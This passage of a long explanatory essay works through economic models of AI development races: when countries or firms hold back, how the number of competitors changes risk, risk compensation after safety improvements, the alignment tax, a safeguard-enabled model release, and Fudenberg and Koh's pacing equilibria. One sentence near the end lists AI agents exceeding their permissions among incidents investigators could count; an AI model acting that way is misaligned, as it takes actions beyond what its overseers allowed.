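Ash's figure of 50% is right only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If a disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. One commenter objects that winning might be as good as a disaster is bad, especially to leaders who hope that superintelligence would stop them ageing and dying, which would bring the threshold back to 50%.

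Restraint still fails against a rival that is certain to build, because the essay assumes that only the first system matters. Its author notes in a comment that this changes if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. Suppose each system independently has a chance q of causing one, and D is nine times V. Once q is above about 11%, building is the wrong choice whatever the rival does. A small increase in the estimated risk would therefore take the countries from a prisoner's dilemma, through a narrow range in which they need to trust each other, to a game in which neither wants to build.

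The cancellation argument also no longer holds if the rival might not race. In the RAND model, restraint is the better choice once a country is more than 12/c confident that its rival will hold back, so a larger c does make restraint more attractive whenever there is some doubt that the rival will race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the rival's racing among the assumptions that the case for racing needs.

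US officials often speak of a race, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Others point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plans are weak evidence of a national programme, but a government that wanted to race could use them. Rendall and colleagues also warn that talk of a race could push China into joining one. This is a real danger in a coordination game, where a country that expects its rival to accelerate has reason to accelerate too.

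The payoffs that drive a country's decision may not be the country's own. In a 2023 article for Time, Katja Grace argued that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. If those researchers and investors shape a country's decision, the relevant A − B is their own gain from arriving first. The country could then accelerate even when its citizens' payoffs make mutual restraint stable.

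## Does the number of competing firms raise the risk? Two models that disagree

If companies' own ambitions drive a race, the number of companies may matter as well as the number of countries. Two recent models differ on how. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more firms makes AGI more dangerous. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two rivals are the worst case and that each extra rival makes firms more careful. Mattias Polborn, a Vanderbilt economist, also worked on the first model.

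### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

The simple race below has the same trade-off between speed and safety as the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The formulas are illustrative and aren't taken from that model, but they reproduce its main results.

Each firm has resources R and puts a share s of them into speed. It reaches AGI at a random time, at a rate of R × s a year, and the race ends when the first firm succeeds. The winner's AGI causes a disaster with probability equal to the winner's s. The winner gets 1 and the others get nothing if the AGI is safe, but every firm loses 0.5 if there is a disaster.

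Let U be the discounted payoff that a firm expects from the race. A little more speed makes the firm likelier to win now, which is worth (1 − s) − 0.5s, or 1 − 1.5s. But winning ends the race, so the firm gives up U. More speed also makes its AGI more dangerous if it does win, at a cost of 1.5s. At the best choice, the gain equals the cost:

1 − 1.5s − U = 1.5s, which gives s = (1 − U)/3

A firm that expects to gain a lot from the race is therefore careful. Splitting the pool among more firms lowers what each expects to gain, because only one firm can win the prize but a disaster hits them all. Each firm then puts a larger share into speed, and since the pool is the same size, total speed rises.

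The table assumes that spending the whole pool on speed would produce AGI in two years on average, and that firms discount the future at 5% a year.

| Firms sharing the pool | Speed share, which is also the risk when AGI arrives | Average years to AGI | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7% | 11.3 | 0.73 | 13.9% |
| 2 | 27.9% | 7.2 | 0.22 | 26.8% |
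| 3 | 31.6% | 6.3 | 0.07 | 31.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 6.0 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 34.4% | 5.8 | −0.04 | 34.6% |
| 10 | 36.4% | 5.5 | −0.12 | 36.9% |

### Racing at a loss

The critical market size in this example is four firms. With five, each firm expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off, yet it still races. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's authors, explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school. A disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Each of the five firms expects −0.03 from the race. If one dropped out while the others carried on, it would expect −0.13.

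The article suggests this could explain why some AI company leaders warn about the technology while pushing to build it. It could, but a leader who simply believed their own firm was more careful than its rivals would behave the same way.

Extra resources bring the outcome of the race closer, whether it is good or bad. Below the critical size, firms expect a gain, and bringing that gain closer raises U, so they have more to lose and the risk falls. Above it, firms expect a loss, and bringing that loss closer lowers U, so the risk rises.

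The number of firms isn't enough to tell which side of the cutoff a market is on. In the simple race, the cutoff is 2 + 1/D, where D is each firm's loss from a disaster relative to the prize. Raising D from 0.5 to 1 would lower the cutoff from four firms to three. If D stayed at 0.5 but the risk rose with the square of the speed share, the cutoff would be seven.

### Mergers, resource limits, commitments and a public competitor

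Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and cautious public entry can each improve welfare in some environments. The simple race model shows when these policies might work.

Merging two of three firms and keeping their combined resources lowers the risk from 31.6% to 27.9%. Closing one of the three without passing on its resources lowers the risk only to 28.7%. This fits Dziuda's suggestion, in the UChicago Harris article, to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain so that they have room for safety as well as speed. Above the critical size, that support would raise the risk and a limit on resources would lower it.

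If one of two firms commits to spending 25% on speed instead of 27.9%, the race becomes worth more to its rival, which then has more to lose and cuts its own share to 27.3%. The risk falls to 26.2%. Most of the benefit goes to the rival, whose expected payoff rises to 0.180, while the committed firm's rises only from 0.163 to 0.164. Committing to 20% would leave the firm worse off than making no commitment, so self-interest supports only a small commitment in this example.

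That gives firms a reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argues in the same article that their calls for industry-wide regulation need not be purely public-spirited, because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

The article also reports that a safety-first government project could encourage private firms to be more cautious. In the simple race, this depends on what the firms would get if the project won. Suppose a public project as large as each of two private firms spends 10% of its resources on speed. If the firms would get nothing from its success, they increase their own share spent on speed slightly, to 28.9%, but the overall risk still falls to 26.1% because the careful project sometimes wins. If the project would share the prize equally between them, they reduce that share to 26.8% and the overall risk falls to 24.1%.

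### When only the least restrained firm matters

Polborn's model takes its risk structure from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who wrote in 1983 about *weakest-link* goods. For example, an island's sea wall protects everyone only as well as its lowest stretch, so nobody can rely on a neighbour's higher wall. Hirshleifer found that people voluntarily provide much more of such goods than of ordinary public goods. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a player who provides less safety also has a better chance of winning a prize.

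Each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, x. A disaster happens if the highest x chosen by anyone reaches some unknown level, which has probability F(x_max). If there is no disaster, player i wins with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α)

where α measures how decisive an advantage is. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −1. Someone with π = 0.5 would be indifferent between surviving as a loser and taking a gamble with a two-thirds chance of winning and a one-third chance of disaster.

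Polborn illustrates π with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. On first hearing that an atomic bomb might ignite the oceans, Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than take the chance, which implies a π of zero. He later set a limit of about three in a million and went ahead when calculations put the risk slightly below it.

A player whose x is below the highest can raise it and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk, so in equilibrium all players choose the same x. Suppose one of them then raises x by 1% above the rest.

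Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. If the world survives, that is worth π times as much. Against this, everyone's chance of survival falls by ε percent, where ε is the *survival elasticity*, the percentage fall in the chance of survival from a 1% increase in x. Survival is worth 1 + π/N to the player, because it avoids the loss of 1 and keeps a one-in-N chance of the prize. The step doesn't pay if

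(N − 1)/N² × απ ≤ ε × (1 + π/N)

Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives Polborn's condition:

(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε

With π = 0.5 and α = 1, the left side is 0.100 for two players, 0.073 for five and 0.043 for ten. If the risk rises linearly with x, the lowest equilibrium risk is 9.1% for two players, 6.8% for five and 4.1% for ten. As in the one-developer example, the slope makes no difference. A single developer takes no risk, because in this model a stronger technology is useful only for beating rivals.

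More players mean less risk because one player's small step is less likely to decide who wins, while the player's own loss in a disaster hardly changes. In Polborn's words, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die." A player with many rivals also has a smaller chance of the prize, and so less to lose, which partly offsets the reduction in risk. Polborn proves that this effect is too weak to reverse the result when π is at most 1.

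### The most reckless player and the size of the step

If players value winning differently, only the highest π affects the risk. The player with that value gains most from stepping ahead, and the others match its level because holding back alone would lower their chance of winning without making anyone safer. Suppose four of five firms have π = 0.1 and the fifth has π = 0.5. The risk is 6.8%, the same as if all five had π = 0.5, and persuading the four cautious firms to care even more about disaster would not lower it. If the fifth firm also had π = 0.1, the risk would be 1.5%.

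These figures describe the best equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for every firm to choose the loosest possible restrictions, because a firm that tightens its restrictions alone doesn't reduce the risk. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in treating the best equilibrium as a natural one for firms to settle on, and notes that they would reach it if they moved in turn. But with each added firm, the others have one more firm to trust, and the model doesn't show whether ten firms would find it harder than two to reach the best equilibrium.

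The condition also covers only small changes in x. When advantages are decisive and there are many rivals, a firm can gain from a large increase. With α = 10, π = 0.5 and ten players, the condition allows a risk of 30%. At that level, though, a player who raised x by 30% would increase its chance of winning from 10% to about 60%, which is worth the extra danger. Large increases stop being worthwhile only once the risk reaches 39%. In one of Polborn's examples, with α = 30, π = 0.1 and ten players, the formula gives a risk of 21%, but ruling out gains from large increases raises it to 34%. The risk is still highest with two players in both examples (50% and 42%), but adding players reduces it less than the formula implies.

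### The source of the disagreement

The fixed pool doesn't fully explain the disagreement, even though Polborn's model has no pool to split and restraint uses up no resources. In the simple race above, the risk also rises if each new firm brings its own resources. Starting from the two-firm case, it goes from 28% to 35% with five firms and 37% with ten. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also gives every firm its own computing power, and in its baseline each firm races harder as rivals are added.

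Whose system can cause the disaster matters more. In the simple race, a firm's extra danger counts only if that firm wins, so one of ten equal firms faces the consequences of its own recklessness a tenth of the time. In Polborn's model, a firm that steps ahead of the rest faces them every time. Changing this assumption in Polborn's model, with α = 1, π = 0.5 and a straight-line risk, reverses the result:

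| Systems that can cause a disaster | Effect of a small step on the chance of winning | Risk with 2 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least restrained firm's (Polborn) | Shrinks as rivals are added | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| The winner's | Shrinks as rivals are added | 14.3% | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| Every firm's, independently | Shrinks as rivals are added | 17.4% | 29.6% | 34.3% |
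| The least restrained firm's | Same however many rivals | 9.1% | 10.2% | 10.6% |

In the third row, each firm is exactly as careful as in Polborn's model, and gets more careful as rivals are added. The total risk rises anyway because more systems could go wrong. Polborn avoids this result by assuming that all players develop versions of one technology with a single unknown danger level, so if the least restrained system is safe, the others are too. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar assumption in *Racing to Ruin*, where the hazard depends only on the leading firm's technology.

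The last row changes how rivals compete. In Polborn's contest, a small step matters less when there are more rivals. In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows any capabilities, a small gain in score raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. This change alone removes the advantage of having more firms, even if only the least restrained firm matters.

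### What a competition authority could conclude

A competition authority that accepted the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would see a safety benefit in many mergers, because fewer firms would divide the same pool more cautiously. An authority that accepted Polborn's model would worry about a merger that cut the field from five firms to two, which raises the risk from 6.8% to 9.1% in the example. It would also consider which firms were merging, because buying a cautious firm removes a competitor and leaves the most reckless one in place, while putting the most reckless firm under more careful management could lower the risk for everyone.

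In both models, the risk is lower with one developer than with two. It falls from 28% to 18% in the simple race and from 9% to zero in Polborn's example. This is a weak argument for allowing a monopoly, because neither calculation includes higher prices or the danger of giving one company so much power, and a monopolist at home may still face rivals abroad.

Competition can also affect *when* firms deploy AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. They find that firms may hold off to learn from a rival's experiments, in which case too few enter. But an advantage to moving first can also lead firms to deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are more alike. In Polborn's model, by contrast, extra firms add no risk of their own because the danger is shared.

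An authority could look for evidence on how firms behave and how dangerous their systems are. It could compare the share of staff and computing power that firms give to safety before and after a rival enters or merges. A fall in that share after entry would fit Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. If the market already had at least two firms, a steady or rising share would fit Polborn's model. Entry often coincides with new investment and technical advances, so a few cases wouldn't settle the matter.

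Even clear evidence that firms became more careful wouldn't show that the industry was safer, because the first and third rows of the table predict the same behaviour. To tell them apart, the authority would need to know whether different firms' systems fail for the same reasons. It could have testers run the same dangerous scenarios on every firm's models. Extra firms would add little risk if the more restricted models failed only in scenarios where the least restricted one also failed, but every new firm would add some risk if each model failed in different scenarios.

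Experiments could test the behavioural part more cleanly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* always matched participants in pairs, so repeating it with groups of two, five and ten would show how people respond to more rivals. In some groups, the least careful member could determine everyone's risk, and in others the winner could. The models predict that adding rivals would make the first kind of group more careful and the second kind less careful.

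## When better safety methods lead developers to take more risk

A firm's caution can also depend on how good its safety methods are. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to make AI safer and every developer adopts it, but a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses this puzzle to introduce a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe.

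In the model, competing developers face a *safety–performance trade-off*, in which a more capable system is also more dangerous. A better safety method directly reduces the risk at any given level of performance. It also leads developers to increase performance, because they can now go further before the danger outweighs the gain. Economists call this response *risk compensation*.

### A complete offset

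One developer is enough to show how the response can cancel the direct effect. Suppose it picks performance x to maximise

x^a · exp(−x/k)

The first factor is the value of the AI if nothing goes wrong, and the second is the chance that nothing does. The quality of the safety methods is k. Raising x by 1% raises the value by a percent and lowers the chance of survival by x/k percent. The developer stops when the two are equal, so x = ak, and the risk of disaster is

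1 − exp(−a)

The risk the developer chooses does not depend on k, the quality of the safety methods. With a = 0.2, the risk is 18%. If k doubles, the developer doubles its performance and the risk is still 18%. If performance could not rise, doubling k would reduce the risk to 9.5%.

The better methods raise the developer's expected payoff by 15%, but people who share the danger without sharing the gain are no better off.

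Two assumptions together make the offset complete. First, risk depends only on the ratio x/k, so doubling k lets the developer double x at no extra risk. Second, each extra 1% of performance raises the AI's value by the same percentage, however capable it already is. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post about a similar model, compares this kind of safety work to a price cut on capability.

Other safety methods don't lead the developer to take more risk. Suppose the AI also carries a 10% risk unrelated to its performance, which brings the total risk to 26%. Removing that 10% risk doesn't change the percentage gain or loss from extra performance, so the developer keeps x the same and the total risk falls to 18%.

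The result also changes if performance has a ceiling or if the developer has something to lose. For the second case, suppose the developer already has 0.1 units of performance that carry no risk, so its payoff is (x + 0.1)^a · exp(−x/k).

| Version of the example (a = 0.2) | Risk at k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.1% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Performance cannot exceed 0.3 | 18.1% | 13.9% | 7.2% |
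| Developer already has 0.1 units of safe performance | 9.5% | 13.9% | 16.1% |

In the last row, better safety methods *raise* the risk. With k at 0.5, the developer would add nothing to what it has and run no risk. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once people were flying, further safety work made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly in response.

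Overconfidence can also raise the risk. If a new method increases k by 50% but the developer believes it has doubled k, the risk in the original example rises from 18% to 23%.

### Rivals who are holding back

Competition makes extra performance more valuable. Suppose an equal rival enters, each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and only the winner's AI is dangerous. The risk in the original example rises from 18% to 50%, and doubling k for both developers still doesn't change the risk.

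In the model of Trager and his co-authors, the outcome depends on how close developers are to a *performance boundary*, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Developers that care little about safety may already be at the boundary. If so, they can't increase performance in response to a better safety method, so the method always reduces risk. More cautious developers have room to increase performance, and the risk may not fall until the improvement in safety is large enough to bring them to the boundary. Modeling Cooperation adds that safety insights might encourage research that pushes the boundary outwards, a possibility the model ignores.

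In this model, developers' added risk-taking outweighs the direct benefit of a safety improvement only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the contest function takes a particular form. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely in practice. *Notes on risk compensation* treats such a reversal as typical for a developer that is well below its ceiling and has something to lose, although its author expects most real offsets to be partial.

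*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, finds reversals in a race between two states that can delay deployment. The states climb through three levels of knowledge, with a 25% chance of moving up in each period. At the third level the technology is safe and certain to work. Before that, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level it can also deploy a weaker version with a 5% risk of disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which measures the enmity between the states.

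With the paper's parameter values, and one state starting a level ahead, the formulas give these results for the safest equilibrium:

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Overall risk of disaster, e = 0.3 | Overall risk, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 15% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

When enmity is low, a risk of 25% is enough to make both states wait. If researchers cut it to 15%, both deploy at once and the overall risk more than quadruples. Even a cut to 6% leaves the overall risk higher than it was at 25%. When enmity is high, the states deploy their most powerful versions anyway, so every cut lowers the overall risk. The jumps are abrupt partly because the states have so few options.

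Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold small safety advances until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer. They point to fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers have so far avoided fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial fix might persuade them to deploy these weapons. The advice is risky, though, because it only helps if rivals are in fact holding off on deployment. If they would deploy anyway, keeping a safety method secret makes a disaster more likely.

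### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when computing power gets cheaper. Each developer buys it at a price r and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs), which produce

p = B · Xp^β

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at improving performance and safety, and β and α measure how quickly extra computing power pays off. The variable s is the odds that the developer's system does not cause a disaster, so odds of 9 mean a 90% chance of avoiding one. The important parameter is θ, the percentage by which those odds fall when performance rises by 1% and the developer doesn't spend more on safety.

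Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer loses d if there is one. In the main version of the model, any developer's system can cause a disaster.

If cheaper computing power leads a developer to double both Xp and Xs, its odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so they fall if θ is above α/β. Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies in equilibrium when developers are identical, with cheaper computing power raising the risk if θ is above α/β and lowering it if θ is below.

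The effect can be small. Take two developers with α = β = 0.5, A = 10, B = 1 and d = 1, and halve the price from 1 to 0.5. With θ = 0.5 the risk falls from 26.9% to 24.5%. With θ = 1 it stays at 16.7%, and with θ = 1.5 it rises from 10.9% to 11.6%. (Only the changes are comparable, because in this example a higher θ also makes the systems safer to begin with.)

A government or cloud provider could instead subsidise a single developer. A modest subsidy can raise the risk, but a huge one brings it close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This result assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win. A developer that also wanted a more capable system for its own sake would put some of the subsidy into performance.

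The best choice of which developer to subsidise, if any, depends partly on θ. If θ is fairly high, helping the developer that is better at producing performance is safer than helping its rival, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. If θ is very high, giving no subsidy is safer still. If θ is low and any system can cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is better because it narrows the gap.

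Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer can also fail. Suppose only the winner's system is dangerous, and one developer thinks safety is hard to achieve while the other thinks it is easy. Subsidising the more worried developer is better if their beliefs are far enough apart, but often worse if they are close. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to subsidise the *less* worried one. That developer neglects safety more when it is behind, so a lead improves its behaviour more.

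Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model at many parameter values, but did not prove them. They warn that results for very large subsidies shouldn't guide decisions about moderate ones.

### How large is the alignment tax?

Jensen and colleagues describe a high θ as a large safety tax. Most researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the performance a developer gives up, or the cost it takes on, to make a system safe. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) considers reasoning alone and counts a tax only if the score falls.

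The size of the tax varies a lot, even between similar models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two small open models with the strength of alignment set to 0 and then to 2:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

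One model's mathematics score fell by 2 points and the other's by 17, while both models became more truthful. Whether alignment made them less useful overall depends on what their users want them for.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training inevitably causes. It cites experiments by Huang and colleagues in which more effective safety training did more damage to general abilities. "Inevitably" is too strong, because *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) improved alignment by adding synthetic text to a model's early training data and found only a marginal effect on general abilities.

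Sometimes the trade-off disappears. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their performance and makes them easier to oversee. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In such cases θ is close to zero or negative.

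Regulation can also make safety and performance rise together. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it. In this model, suitable safety standards for both act as a commitment and produce more safety and performance than either no regulation or rules for only one.

A low tax makes developers more likely to adopt a safety method, as *Alignment Pretraining* points out, but it doesn't prevent risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training models on people's ratings, which makes the models more reliable, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

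These test scores don't measure θ either, because they cover only one level of performance, and θ describes how the resources needed for safety grow as performance rises. To estimate θ, a developer would have to hold a series of increasingly capable models to the same safety standard and record how much computing power each one needed to meet it.

### Seat belts and racing cars

The classic evidence for a full offset is Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of safety rules for American cars. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers protected by the new equipment drove less carefully. Some of the data suggested that deaths fell among people in cars but rose among pedestrians.

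Later work on seat belts found a much smaller offset. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they introduced seat-belt laws, and found that wearing seat belts reduced total deaths. They found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless.

*Notes on risk compensation* reports especially strong evidence of a large offset in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Going slightly faster makes a racing driver much more likely to win, but only gets an ordinary driver to their destination a little earlier. An AI developer in a close race is more like the racing driver. But one commenter on the post argues that AI developers are hardly holding back now. If so, they have little room to take more risk in response to better safety methods. The author agrees that this is probably true today, but expects it to change as systems become more valuable and more dangerous.

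Risk compensation also requires people to notice the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and people who ignore the size of a risk won't take more chances when a safeguard reduces it. This is modest evidence against risk compensation, though a company with a safety team and a legal department may be more attentive to risk than the participants were.

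### A safeguard that allowed a release

Anthropic's Mythos models are a real case in which new safeguards led to a more capable release. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company at first judged existing safeguards insufficient and gave only a handful of organisations access. It said wider access would depend on building better safeguards. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

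Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which remained restricted, but it automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Quartz (2026) reports that government bodies and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a universal way around them. An export-control directive interrupted access within days. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September a successor, Fable 5.1, was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners.

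This is good evidence of a response, since Anthropic had tied the release to the safeguards in advance. It doesn't show how much of the direct effect the response cancelled. Comparing Fable 5 with an unprotected version of the same model gives only the direct effect. Without the safeguards, the public would presumably have kept using Opus 4.8, so the useful comparison is between the harm people can do with Fable 5 and with Opus 4.8.

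Better safety methods could raise or lower total losses. In Choi's example, better containment halves the expected loss per unit of AI, but the firm responds by deploying five times as much, so the total expected loss rises from 4 to 10. The firm is still better off, because the extra AI is worth more than the extra losses.

### Evidence of an offset at an AI company

To measure an offset, an investigator would need the risk before a safeguard, the risk after it with performance held fixed, and the risk after the company has adjusted. In the example with a performance ceiling of 0.3, doubling k would cut the risk from 18.1% to 9.5% if performance stayed fixed. After the company adjusts, the risk is 13.9%, so the adjustment cancels about half of the direct effect.

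Testers could estimate a safeguard's direct effect by attacking the same model with and without it. The company's response to the safeguard is harder to observe. It might release a more capable model, release it sooner, open it to more users, let it act with less supervision or drop some of its other tests. Internal records would be the best evidence, particularly if they showed that the company had decided to withhold a model and reversed that decision once the safeguard was ready. A more capable release would not be enough by itself, because AI companies release more capable models all the time. The investigator would have to show that the company moved faster than expected from its earlier releases, or faster than similar companies without the safeguard.

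Investigators should measure total harm as well as harm per use. If a filter halves the share of attacks that succeed but the company then lets four times as many attackers reach the model, successful attacks double. A company may take months to respond to a new safeguard, so a study that ends a few weeks after its introduction would record only the direct effect. Disasters are too rare to count, so investigators would have to rely on smaller incidents, such as successful misuse or agents exceeding their permissions. But a safeguard might reduce those incidents while encouraging a company to build something more likely to cause a disaster.

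## When rival firms hold back without being forced: Fudenberg and Koh

A company can also decide how far to push capability by watching its rivals. Most of the race models so far leave this out because each developer chooses only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia let two firms change speed at any moment and work out when profit alone would lead both to hold back. Their paper appeared in September 2026, the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing frontier AI development.

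### Two firms and a moving threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm, the leader, is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. At or below the threshold, there is no risk. The risk depends on how far the leader is above the threshold, so if the leader pauses, the risk continues until the threshold catches up.

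A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

where α is larger than β. Suppose α = 0.10, β = 0.04 and one unit of capability is a year's work at full speed. A year of racing then raises a firm's own profit by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 4%. If both race, both grow by about 6%.

The model centres on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while a firm that is ahead may race a little further before waiting for the threshold or its rival. If the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then move along it together at speed g.

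### When pacing pays

Take two firms that are level and exactly on the threshold, and let the hazard rate above it be a constant λ. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year with no risk. Discounted at a rate r, those profits are worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

times current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so racing is worth

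1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which means

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. With r = 0.10, α − β = 0.06 and g = 0.5, it is 3% a year.

A hazard of 3% a year gives a 26% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms are willing to race at any hazard below 3%, because they count only their own lost profits. Someone who shared the danger but not the profits would want them to pace at any hazard above zero.

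### The temptation to break away

Even if both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, one of them might do better still by racing while the other paces. If the rival responds at once by racing too, the firm that broke away gets only the joint racing payoff. If the rival never responds, the firm's profit grows at α − gβ, and breaking away is worth 1/(r − (α − gβ) + λ). This is less than joint pacing only when

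λ > (1 − g)α

which is 5% a year in the example.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | One races, rival keeps pacing | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 | Racing only |
| 4% | 14.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 14.3 | 10.0 | 12.5 | Pacing only |

The payoffs are in years of current profit. Below 3%, no threat can keep a firm on the threshold, because the worst its rival can do is race, and the firm already prefers that both race.

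Between 3% and 5%, restraint depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing is an equilibrium because a firm that breaks away expects its rival to follow. Racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down against a rival set on racing loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down in this situation earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once.

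The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium firms would reach. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants' early choices tended to be self-reinforcing, which suggests that first moves could matter a great deal. Fudenberg and Koh report in their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, that Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too. Executives in the middle region would say this, but saying it doesn't commit them to a pause.

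Above 5%, the racing strategy stops being an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead gains by staying on the threshold while the lead lasts, even against a rival that always races. The label "pacing only" slightly overstates the result for this region, because if two firms are exactly level and one races, the other can't lower the risk by slowing down. When firms see each other's progress only after a delay, joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at any hazard.

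Starting late can also rule out restraint. Suppose the firms are level with each other but already above the threshold, with a hazard of 4%. If they pause until the threshold catches up, they earn no growth and still face the hazard in the meantime. Under the model's formulas, pausing is worthwhile only if the threshold would catch up within about two years. In this example, if both firms raced for two years after passing the threshold, the wait would be too long, and both would then race for ever.

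Cooperation between firms does not always mean safety, either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that if firms are patient enough and gain enough from their own progress, the middle region contains equilibria that give both firms higher payoffs than pacing does. In these equilibria, the firms take turns developing at a risky speed, each letting the other go ahead because it trusts that it will get its own turn.

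### Hidden progress

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice a burst of racing until later. An extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model adds a lag of L years before capability becomes visible, earns profit and creates risk. A firm that starts racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps it afterwards.

The lag matters only in the middle region. Below it, pacing fails even if firms see everything at once, and above it, a firm has no reason to break away even if nobody is watching. In between, there is a longest lag that pacing can survive:

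| Gain from own progress (α) | Loss from rival's progress (β) | Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 3.2% | 1.5 years |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 4% | 9.3 years |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 4% | 7 months |

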